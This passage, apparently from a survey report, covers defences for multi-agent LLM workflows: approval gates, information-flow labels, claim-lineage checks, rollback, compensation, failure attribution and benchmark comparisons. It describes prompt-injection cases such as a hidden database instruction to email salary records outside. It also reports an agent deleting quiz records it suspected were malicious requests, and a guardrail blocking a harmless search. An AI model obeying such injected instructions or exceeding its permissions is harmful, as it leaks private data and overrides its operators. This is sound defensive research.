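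The user never talks to the notification agent, which sends the salary email. If that agent is in a nested run, the orchestrator is waiting for its reply, so a request for approval has to pause both agents. OpenAI's SDK supports this. The program has to save the pending call and both agents' histories so that the work can resume from the same point, perhaps hours later.

Pausing for approval is useful only if the approver sees enough to judge the action. If a box only asks whether to send an email, a user who has just requested one is likely to approve it without checking. A more useful request would show the final address, the attachment and where each came from, and would warn the user if the address differs from the one in the original request. The approval should apply only to that exact call, so the agent should have to ask again if it then changes the address. After a long wait, the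 control plane should also repeat its other checks, since the data or the user's permissions may have changed.

The choice of approver also matters. MAS-Guard asks the user for approval, which works when an outsider has hijacked the workflow. But in the education test, the user making the request was posing as an e-learning director and would have approved it. Rules that protect a company or a third party from the user need to block the action or require approval from someone on the company's side.

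Both systems need a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. Microsoft's engine requires the program to stop the action if it has no way to reach an approver. Kachuee and colleagues withheld every action that needed approval in their experiments instead of simulating approvals, so their results do not show how often users would approve a harmful action.

### Opaque agents

These controls are easiest to apply when the operator can insert checks into an agent's loop, which does not require access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. Kachuee and colleagues can add such checks to agents built with OpenAI's or Google's toolkits. With an opaque agent, MAS-Guard can check only the messages the agent sends and receives.

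A control plane can still register the agent at that boundary, restrict whom it may contact through the workflow, and apply charters in both directions. Suppose an outside company supplies the notification agent. The operator could remove salary records from event 6 before the agent receives it, so the agent could not leak them. But if the operator sends the agent confidential statistics and the agent forwards a copy to someone else, its delivery report (event 9) may look normal. MAS-Guard may also miss injections, corrupted memory and hidden tool use inside the agent, and it cannot undo what the agent has already done.

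The best remedy may be to give an opaque agent less to do. The outside agent could write the email and return the text, and a function on the operator's own system could send it. The operator could then check the address at event 7 and stop the call.

### Agents with different owners

MAS-Guard assumes that a trusted operator runs the software connecting the agents. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's, each company can guard its own agent, but neither has reason to trust a control plane that the other runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this situation by dividing the ten agents in their simulated town among three organisations.

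In one arrangement, a single organisation hosted the control plane, kept the only log and judged complaints. In the other, each action was a signed entry in a shared record, and every organisation checked it with its own software. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own accepted it. The researchers ran each arrangement five times with an honest host organisation and five times with a dishonest one. The dishonest host exempted its own agents from the rules, deleted their crimes from its log and filed false reports against others.

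| | Crimes | Complaints about real crimes upheld | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | – | – |
| Central host, dishonest | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | – | – |
| Shared record, one organisation dishonest | 0 | – | 0 of 55 |

An ordinary central control plane was therefore sufficient as long as its host was honest. The results with a dishonest host mostly confirm that the software worked as designed, because the researchers scripted the cheating and the agents had no means of attacking the protocol. The researchers treated these results as checks of the set-up. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol and all three designed its rule system, though they registered their studies in advance and published the code and data.

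If every other organisation must agree to an action, two dishonest organisations out of three still cannot push through a forbidden one when the honest organisation refuses. This requirement also gives each organisation a veto, which a competitor could use to reject valid actions and disrupt the others' work. The experiment did not test this because the dishonest organisation still applied the rules correctly to everyone else.

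Outside a simulation, a shared record can prevent an action only if carrying it out requires another party's system. A seller can refuse a buyer's invalid order, but it cannot stop the buyer's agent from emailing the seller's price list through the buyer's own mail server. The rules must also depend on facts that code can check, such as which tool an agent called and how often it had called that tool before. Each recipient must still judge whether a permitted message is misleading.

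## How can a workflow trace and undo a bad claim or data flow?

Permission rules control who may act and who may message whom. Other controls track content from step to step. They record where data came from, check whether claims are true, and help an operator undo an action or find the step that went wrong.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data has a trust label and a secrecy label. The trust label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted, meaning an attacker could have written some of it). The secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data.

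When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter version of each label:

trust(x, y) = U if either x or y is U, otherwise T

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES cannot determine which inputs influenced a language model's reply, so it labels the reply as if all of them did. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

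Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules:

- A consequential action, such as sending an email, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted.
- Data may leave only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES for a single agent. In the office workflow, the control plane would have to pass the labels along with messages between agents. Suppose the database has a notes field that any employee can edit, and an attacker has hidden an instruction there to send salary records to an outside address.

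| Event | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User request | Trusted | Anyone |
| 4. Query result, including the notes | Untrusted | Human resources staff |
| 5. Database agent's reply | Untrusted | Human resources staff |
| 6. Message to the notification agent | Untrusted | Human resources staff |
| 7. Send call to the outside address | Untrusted | Human resources staff |

Both rules block event 7, because untrusted text influenced the decision to send and the recipient does not work in human resources. No model has to recognise the attack, so rewording the instruction does not help the attacker.

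### The loss of flexibility

The first rule would also block the email the user asked for. The database agent's reply becomes untrusted once the agent reads the notes, and every later message inherits that label, even if nobody has tampered with the notes.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. It stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In the office workflow, the orchestrator could have the contents of "variable 1" emailed to the address in the user's request. The orchestrator has not read the notes, so its decision and the address remain trusted. The rule for the email tool can then require a trusted decision and recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

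If the task requires a summary of the hidden text, FIDES gives the text to a separate language model that has no tools, an idea from Willison, and stores the summary in another variable. An instruction in that text could still spoil the summary, for example by making it blank, but could not change where the email goes.

The planner sometimes needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether a message asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that. An attacker might change the answer, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

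Some tasks remain impossible by design. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the first rule is meant to prevent. FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests but completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

The secrecy labels can also be too strict. Suppose the user wants to email department statistics to a manager outside human resources. The statistics come from records that only human resources staff may read, so they inherit that restriction and the second rule blocks the email. The operator could provide a trusted function that calculates averages and then lets more people read them. But someone has to decide which averages are safe to release, because the average for a department with one employee reveals that employee's data.

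*Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to a command shell for agents, describes a looser policy that requires an action to satisfy only one of the two rules. Data may then go to someone who is not a permitted reader if nothing untrusted influenced the action. This policy can distinguish the payroll email from the salary attack, unlike a filter that checked only the text of event 6. A user in human resources who asks to send salary records to the payroll provider supplies the address directly. If the salary figures are also trusted, that email passes the first rule, while the attacker's email fails both. However, an attacker could still trigger unwanted emails to permitted readers.

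FIDES controls direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. If an agent sends reminders only to departments that are over budget, anyone who sees the reminders learns which departments those are. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading anything secret.

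The method also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, as does a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). An opaque agent does not fit this assumption well. The operator cannot see how the agent has combined its data, so the safest choice is to mark its replies as untrusted and give them the secrecy labels of everything it has received.

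### Checking one claim at a time

Trusted data can still be wrong. For example, an outdated headcount from the company's own database could pass both of FIDES's rules. Xie and colleagues, who modelled how false claims spread, also built a layer that checks claims as they pass between agents and leaves the connections between those agents unchanged.

A language model first splits each message into claims small enough to check separately. A smaller model then compares each claim with a lineage graph, a record of earlier claims, their sources and the links between them. If confirmed claims support the new one, the layer accepts it and records it as confirmed. If they contradict it, the layer returns it to the sender. The treatment of an uncertain claim, which they neither support nor contradict, depends on the mode:

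- *Speed* forwards the claim with a tag that marks it as unverified.
- *Balanced* verifies the claim if it comes from a hub, such as an orchestrator, and otherwise forwards it with a tag.
- *Strict* verifies every uncertain claim.

To verify a claim, the layer retrieves evidence from a knowledge base, and a language model judges the claim against that evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the claim goes forward with a tag, and the graph does not treat it as confirmed.

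For example, suppose the database agent replies in event 5: "Sales has 42 employees, Support has 17, and the average salary in Support is €51,000." The layer has already confirmed from the staff directory that Sales has 48 employees and Support has 17. In balanced mode, the layer would handle the message as follows.

| Claim | Result of the comparison | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sales has 42 employees | Contradicted | Return it with the directory entry as evidence |
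| Support has 17 employees | Supported | Accept it |
| The average salary in Support is €51,000 | Uncertain | Accept it with a tag, because the database agent is not a hub |

The layer holds the whole message because it contains the contradicted claim. The database agent receives the evidence and a request to rewrite, checks its query and finds that it used last year's table. It sends a new reply with the figure 48, and the layer releases it. When the orchestrator repeats the salary figure in event 6, the layer checks it because the orchestrator is a hub. If the knowledge base has no salary data, the figure reaches the notification agent with its tag, and the operator needs a rule on whether to email unverified figures.

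The layer limits the number of rewrites. Once an agent reaches the limit, the layer removes any claim that is still contradicted and sends the rest, so the workflow does not get stuck.

Detecting bad claims helps little unless the workflow also blocks and returns them. When Xie and colleagues kept detection but turned off blocking, only 3% of runs produced an uninfected result, compared with 2% without any defence. The version without blocking also used almost five times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

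The layer can also enforce an error. If Sales has shrunk to 42 people but the directory is out of date, the layer will reject the correct figure. The graph stores a time for each claim, so an operator could make old confirmations expire.

If a confirmed claim later proves false, the operator can follow the graph's links to find claims that depend on it. Xie and colleagues' software can also build the graph from old logs, even for workflows that ran without the layer, and show which agent introduced a claim. The operator then knows which work to redo, but still has to reverse any actions that the agents based on the claim.

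### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a workflow's state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorts checkpoint systems by whether they save the agent framework's own state, the files in its workspace, or the state of the operating system or virtual machine. If an operator finds a wrong headcount in event 5, they can restore the state saved after event 4 and let the database agent try again.

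The operator has to roll back every agent that received the error. If the operator rolls back only the database agent, the wrong figure remains in the orchestrator's history. Jing and colleagues conclude that shared memory and topology make rollback much harder in a multi-agent system than with a single agent.

Restoring a checkpoint does not recall an email that has already been sent, and it can lead the notification agent to send it again. If the checkpoint dates from before event 7, the restored agent has no record of sending the email. Some services detect and reject repeated requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents write different tool calls after a restore, which can make a repeated request look new to the service.

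*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat a payment. It advises developers to record irreversible effects and reuse the recorded result instead of making the call again. This record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

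### Compensating actions

A workflow can approximately reverse some of its outside effects, for example by cancelling a booking. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987, relies on such reversals. It breaks a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If one of the short transactions fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for those it has already completed.

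*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. Compensation would undo the bookings in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee, so compensation does not always restore the original situation.

Developers of ordinary software can write the compensations in advance because they know the order of the steps, but an agent often chooses its steps as it goes. RAC therefore logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for all completed calls in reverse order. The log provides the details needed for this, such as the booking reference for a cancellation. A developer or toolmaker can specify which tool reverses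 which. Otherwise, a language model has to work out the pairs.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three scenarios with failures that the agent's instructions did not mention, running each three times. They compared it with an ordinary agent instructed to recover from failures, and with *SagaLLM* (2025), which plans the work and its compensations in advance. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it.

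| System | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

RAC's advantage over the agent with instructions disappeared with the stronger model, although nine runs are too few for a reliable ranking. In the hardest scenario, the last of three flight bookings always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. No system using GPT-5.4 managed to cancel both.

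If RAC finds no compensating tool, it assumes that the call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and raising an error for each would disrupt normal work. In the office workflow, however, RAC would assume that the sent email left nothing to undo. An operator should mark tools with irreversible effects, such as the one that sends email, as irreversible.

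Compensation is also harder when several agents act at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, if one agent cancels a flight, another may need to cancel the airport taxi it booked for that flight.

### Effects that cannot be reversed

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how reversible they are. The examples in the table are illustrative.

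| Class | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act freely | Reading from a database |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time | Changing someone's access rights |
| Irreversible | Never act without approval | Emailing data to an outsider |

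An action can be fully undone only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The salary email fails the third condition. Restoring the database from a backup doesn't retract the email, and the outsider can ignore a request to delete it.

In Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue of 536 tools, 203 have some effect, and 115 of those have irreversible effects. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the catalogue's, and 67 were higher, so the catalogue may understate the problem.

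Restoring an earlier state can also destroy good work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change. Restoring the agent's backup erased the later change in all eight cases. Another method tried to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and in the other four it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

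Since nobody can reverse event 7, the operator has to stop it before it happens. Holding outgoing emails in a queue for a few minutes would give slower checks time to finish. Waghmare and Sufi's software can also require approval for any outgoing call once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recorded runs of a single agent. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a rule that paused every write. It would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule.

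### Finding the step where a failure began

To prevent a failure from recurring, the operator has to find its source, which may not be clear from the agents' outputs alone. For example, if the database agent returns last year's figures, either its query was wrong or the orchestrator asked for the wrong year.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps trace failures, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The record of each run included the full input and output of every step, the tool calls and the system's configuration. An AI investigator with all this information identified the agent at fault in 66% of runs and the step at fault in 30%. Without the inputs and the configuration, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator re-run parts of the workflow raised its accuracy on steps from 30% to 33%.

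In those tests, the investigator also knew the correct answer to the original task, which an operator often does not. With a full record but without the answer, it found the right step in 26% of runs.

Even experts can disagree about which step was to blame. Chen and colleagues blame the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If the database agent gives a wrong figure but the orchestrator is responsible for checking it, they blame the orchestrator for missing the error. When their experts labelled steps independently, agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

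Results on the Who&When benchmark show that newer models are better at identifying the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the benchmark and reported step accuracies of about 26% on its short runs, which average 9 steps, and 9% on its long ones, which average 29. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models.

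| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

Judging from the percentages, the test seems to have used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. In long runs, these models usually identified the right agent but named the wrong step more often than the right one. An operator could use such a model to decide which agent's steps to read first.

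Tracing a fault seems to be much harder with several agents than with one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from one of its tests because models already find the faulty step in nearly all of them.

High scores for attribution tools can also be misleading. In test runs reported in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these failures occurred because a single tool-using agent gave up early, and the labelling method placed the fault where the agent stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. An operator choosing an attribution tool should therefore check that it is more accurate than this rule, and should not expect every failure to have one faulty step.

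### Testing a suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone cannot show whether an event caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They recommend restoring the workflow to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause, and rerunning from that point.

In the office workflow, an investigator could restore the state after event 4, remove the hidden instruction from the query result and continue with a simulated email service. If the agents still try to email the salary records, something other than the instruction can cause the failure. Because a model's replies vary, the investigator would need several runs with the instruction and several without it.

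This test depends on an accurate restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, so comparing them only with each other would have missed a problem. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

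### What the log needs to contain

Each of these methods needs different information, so an operator has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

| Information to record | Use |
|---|---|
| Sender, receiver and order of every event | Following data or a claim through the workflow |
| Full input and output of every step | Distinguishing a bad answer from a bad request |
| Arguments, result and status of every tool call | Compensating for completed actions and not repeating them |
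| Labels, claims and the results of checks | Finding everything derived from a bad source |
| Instructions, tools and model versions | Recreating the original set-up |
| Checkpoints, including the random number state | Testing a suspected cause |

The operator can log only the messages for an opaque agent. A complete log is sensitive. In the office workflow, it would contain every salary record the database agent had read, so the operator should restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the database.

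## Which approach stops more when both are tested?

In two 2026 evaluations, researchers tested guardrails and workflow governance against the same attacks. In the MAS-Guard evaluation by Kachuee and colleagues, local guardrails stopped most attacks on single agents, and system-wide checks stopped most attacks on groups of agents. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims, the defences differed most in how many runs still finished with a usable result.

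### Six benchmarks and three models

Kachuee and colleagues used six benchmarks (sets of test cases), four of which involve several agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers teams that write code or solve mathematical problems while an attacker controls one agent, input or message. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers teams of four agents in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. AgentLeak is the privacy benchmark in which most leaks occurred in messages between agents. OmniLeak has the same orchestrator, database agent and notification agent as the office workflow. Its code was unavailable, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

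| Benchmark | Agents | Attack cases | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Several | 1,000 | The attacker hijacks the task, disrupts it or extracts information |
| TAMAS | Several | 355 | The attacker's tool runs, or a judge finds that the attacker reached the goal |
| AgentLeak | Several | 666 | Sensitive data leaks in an output, a message or a tool call |
| OmniLeak | Several | 1,000 | Private data leaks (scored by severity) |
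| OverThink | One | 2,324 | The model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as normal |
| Agent Security Bench | One | 1,270 | The attacker's tool runs |

MAS-Guard cut the overall attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. In the office workflow, the first two models leaked almost nothing even without a guardrail, scoring 0.1% each. MAS-Guard reduced Grok-4.3's score there from 16.3% to 0.1%.

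### Local guardrails and system checks

To find out what each part of MAS-Guard contributes, Kachuee and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6-Terra, switching off one part at a time. The overall rates in the table below come from their paper. For this report, we calculated the other two columns by weighting the published rate for each benchmark by its number of attack cases.

| Checks in place | All six benchmarks | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks |
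|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Local guardrails alone | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| System checks alone | 22.0% | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Full MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

On the multi-agent benchmarks, system checks alone did about as well as the full system, and local guardrails alone stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The overall rates make local guardrails appear to provide nearly all the protection, but 54% of the attack cases involve a single agent, which sends no messages to other agents for the system checks to inspect.

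The difference is clearest in ACIArena, where local guardrails barely changed the attack success rate (from 24.0% to 23.8%), while system checks cut it to 11.1%. Many ACIArena attacks travel in messages between agents, which the local guardrails are not designed to inspect. For teams built with the MetaGPT framework, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time with local guardrails alone, and adding semantic checks of the agents' charters reduced that rate to zero.

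The gap on the single-agent benchmarks is partly due to the set-up. Kachuee and colleagues gave the system layer no charter rules for OverThink, so it could not have stopped those attacks. Agent Security Bench is a fairer comparison because the system layer had rules for it. On that benchmark, the system layer reduced attack success from 44.6% to 38.9%, while local guardrails reduced it to 15.0%.

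OverThink also accounts for 35% of all attack cases, and these attacks only waste computation when they succeed. The overall rate therefore gives them too much weight for someone mainly worried about leaked data or unauthorised actions.

OmniLeak skews the multi-agent average in the other direction, because it makes up a third of the multi-agent cases and almost none of them worked on GPT-5.6-Terra. Without OmniLeak, the multi-agent rate is 20.8% with no checks, 16.2% with local guardrails and 7.6% with system checks.

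Deterministic checks of routes, formats and capabilities alone reduced the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Most attacks used permitted routes and ordinary text. The rules were also loose in places. For ACIArena, the control plane allowed messages on routes that were on neither list. The result is therefore weak evidence about a workflow with strict routes, but it suggests that route rules cannot replace checks on content.

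The local guardrails in this test also had more context than a stateless filter would. The check on tool calls can read up to 16 recent messages from its own agent's history. A filter that received only the proposed call would probably have done worse.

### How the rivals did

Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. The next table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Terra, with the same weighting. Its last column gives the average score on harmless tasks, which shows how much legitimate work the agents still completed.

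| Defence | Method | Multi-agent attacks | Single-agent attacks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.0% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| ACI-Sentinel | Trims replies to what the question needs | 13.6% | 39.7% | 47.2% |
| LlamaFirewall | Combines three guardrails | 12.9% | 29.8% | 48.5% |
| AgentDoG | Judges the run so far | 12.8% | 13.1% | 25.5% |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text as data | 12.7% | 5.8% | 45.1% |
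| AgentDoG-1.5 | Judges the run so far | 11.9% | 25.2% | 37.7% |
| Sandwich | Adds a reminder after untrusted text | 10.7% | 39.4% | 50.1% |
| ToolSafe | Judges tool calls and inputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| MAS-Guard | Combines local and system checks | 5.0% | 4.7% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | Hides untrusted data from the planner | 1.4% | 13.9% | 43.3% |

Seven of the eight rival defenses reduced multi-agent attacks by no more than a quarter. Several worked much better on single agents. Delimiter, which only adds an instruction and a pair of tags, nearly eliminated the OverThink attacks but made little difference on ACIArena or AgentLeak.

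The exception was FIDES, which had the lowest attack success rates on ACIArena (1.2%) and AgentLeak (0.0%). Its multi-agent average was lower than MAS-Guard's with all three models. With Muse-Glimmer-30B, FIDES averaged 3.2% and MAS-Guard 4.1%; with Grok-4.3, FIDES averaged 4.0% and MAS-Guard 13.6%. These two defences were the best against multi-agent attacks and the only ones that used information about the whole workflow. MAS-Guard used the agents' roles, and FIDES used the origin of the data.

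The tradeoff for FIDES was lower scores on harmless tasks, but most of the loss with GPT-5.6-Terra came from one benchmark, OverThink. Its accuracy on harmless questions there fell from 81% to 49%, probably because answering them depends on reading retrieved documents that FIDES hides from the planner. On each of the four multi-agent benchmarks, its score stayed within the range that Kachuee and colleagues considered acceptable. With Grok-4.3, however, FIDES also reduced the score on harmless office tasks from 87% to 68%.

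FIDES was also weak on TAMAS. With GPT-5.6-Terra, 8.5% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 7.6% with no defence and 2.5% with MAS-Guard. This is probably because FIDES treats the user and the planning model as trusted, while many TAMAS attacks come through the user's request or an agent's own instructions. An operator could try combining FIDES with charters, since their weaknesses differ, but Kachuee and colleagues did not test the combination.

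### Blocked attacks and finished work

A defence that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the score on harmless tasks matters just as much. Kachuee and colleagues required that score to stay at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for unguarded agents. MAS-Guard met this requirement with all three models. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the score fell from 50.0% to 48.4%, just above the minimum of 47.9%. With the other two models, it fell by about half a percentage point.

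Any loss of useful work was small in these tests, but the agents had little success even without a guardrail. Muse-Glimmer-30B alone scored 18% on AgentLeak's harmless tasks and 25% on those in TAMAS. A guardrail can hardly lower the score on tasks that the agents would fail anyway, so the loss might be larger in a workflow that normally succeeds.

AgentDoG did much more harm, halving the score with GPT-5.6-Terra. In one case, a user asked a factual question about a famous unsolved murder. AgentDoG classified the web search as unsafe, so the agent had no evidence and returned an empty answer.

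The harmless-task score also doesn't measure whether legitimate work gets done during an attack. In one test, an attacker added a malicious instruction to a request for research on quantum computing. MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, so the attack failed but the user got no research. ToolSafe let the request through and stopped the malicious tool call, but the agent did not return to the original task. Delimiter also prevented the attack, and the agent completed one of the two legitimate steps. All three defences receive the same attack score for this case.

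### False claims and unusable results

Xie and colleagues attacked teams of agents by giving them a false claim, then checked whether the claim reached the final result and whether that result was usable. They tested each defence in 1,080 runs, using 20 tasks of each of three kinds, three agent frameworks, three ways of presenting the claim, and two repetitions of each combination.

The researchers compared their own lineage layer, which checks each claim against earlier ones, with other defences. The layer has three modes, called Speed, Balanced and Strict. In the simplest of the other defences, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. For another, they placed a guardrail called AGrail on every message between agents. They also tested control-flow rules inspired by ControlValve.

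| Defence | Final result uninfected | Uninfected and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% |
| Control-flow rules | 76% | 16% |
| AGrail on every message | 79% | 11% |
| Lineage layer, Speed | 89% | 88% |
| Lineage layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% |
| Lineage layer, Strict | 94% | 93% |

AGrail kept the false claim out of most final results, but in about two thirds of all runs the outcome was neither infected nor usable. This may be partly because, when AGrail rejected a message, the experiment replaced all of it with a placeholder, so the next agent lost the correct parts too. The lineage layer instead prompts the sender to correct the disputed claim.

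AGrail greatly reduced the number of usable results even when there was little infection to prevent. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim into teams built with AutoGen, fewer than 2% of final results were infected without any defence. With AGrail, none were infected, but only 8% of runs produced a usable result, compared with 97% with self-review.

The control-flow rules had little to detect, because they concern the order in which agents act, and a false claim does not have to change that order. Much of the 76% probably comes from runs that would have stayed uninfected anyway and from runs that the rules interrupted.

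Whether an unusable result is acceptable depends on the task. An operator would much rather have a failed run than a leak in the case of the salary email, but discarding a routine report over one wrong headcount could do more harm than the error.

In LangGraph teams, when the attacker presented the claim as a security warning, all three modes of the lineage layer kept 77% of results uninfected, slightly less than AGrail's 79%. However, neither AGrail nor the control-flow rules produced any usable results in that setting.

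Xie and colleagues also gave the lineage layer a knowledge base for verifying claims, while the other defences had only the task text and its data source. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Speed mode forwards uncertain claims without checking them in the knowledge base. But the test is better suited to a system built to find false statements than to a guardrail built to find unsafe ones.

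Removing parts of the lineage layer showed how much each contributed. When the layer judged whole messages instead of separate claims, 40% of results were uninfected. The share fell to 14% without any checking of claims, and to 3.1% with checking but no blocking.

Kavathekar and colleagues saw the same problem inside one of their test agents, which noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious but still deleted them.

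### When another team runs the test

Kachuee, Xie and their colleagues all tested systems they had built. Several rival defences appear in more than one study, which gives some indication of how reliable such results are.

AGrail did badly in two studies by researchers who had not developed it. An and colleagues tested it and other defences on three teams of coding agents. The figures below are simple averages across the three teams. The attack figures are also averaged across the three kinds of goal in ACIArena.

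| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 59% |
| Trained injection detector | 72% | 44% |
| Delimiter | 69% | 46% |
| G-Safeguard | 60% | 39% |
| AGrail | 51% | 31% |
| Sandwich | 50% | 61% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 23% | 53% |

AGrail lowered attack success but also nearly halved the share of harmless tasks solved. In the MetaGPT team, that share fell from 58% to 7%. Xie and colleagues also found a low completion rate, so the problem is unlikely to come from one research group's installation alone.

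G-Safeguard is a workflow-level defence that uses the pattern of messages to find and cut off suspicious agents. It stopped attacks less well than AGrail and also caused a third of the harmless tasks to fail. An and colleagues explain that its designers assumed a simpler system, in which identical agents vote on an answer. In a team of specialists, cutting off one agent can remove a skill that no other agent has. A workflow-level defence therefore has no advantage if it does not suit how the workflow divides its tasks.

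In An and colleagues' own test, their defense ACI-Sentinel did by far the best, cutting attack success by about two thirds. When Kachuee and colleagues later tested it on ACIArena with newer models, attack success fell by only 6% to 32% in relative terms: from 24.0% to 22.5% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 40.0% to 29.6% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 58.1% to 39.5% with Grok-4.3. The tests were not identical, because Kachuee and colleagues used their own implementation and a different mix of tasks, but MAS-Guard's lead could shrink in the same way in other tests.

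*AgentDoG* (2026) shows a similar gap. It presents a model trained to judge whole runs and tests it on 500 recorded runs, half of them unsafe. The model caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs, and 90.5% of its alarms were real. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task, caught 97.6%, and 84.7% of its alarms were real. The same process generated both AgentDoG's training data and the test set, although the two used different tools.

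Those figures imply that AgentDoG wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe runs. That may be tolerable for an auditor who reads each finished run once, but in a live workflow AgentDoG checks the run again at each tool call and reply. At a 10% false-alarm rate, seven independent checks would interrupt about half of harmless runs. This may be why AgentDoG halved the harmless-task score in Kachuee and colleagues' test.

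Some second-hand evidence also supports checks between agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test of a six-agent system in which defences at the boundaries between agents, such as signed messages and filtering, cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. With instructions in their system prompts, 67% of the agents were still open to at least one violation of their scope. The two results measure different things, so they do not show how much better the boundary defences were.

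### The effect of the model and the topology

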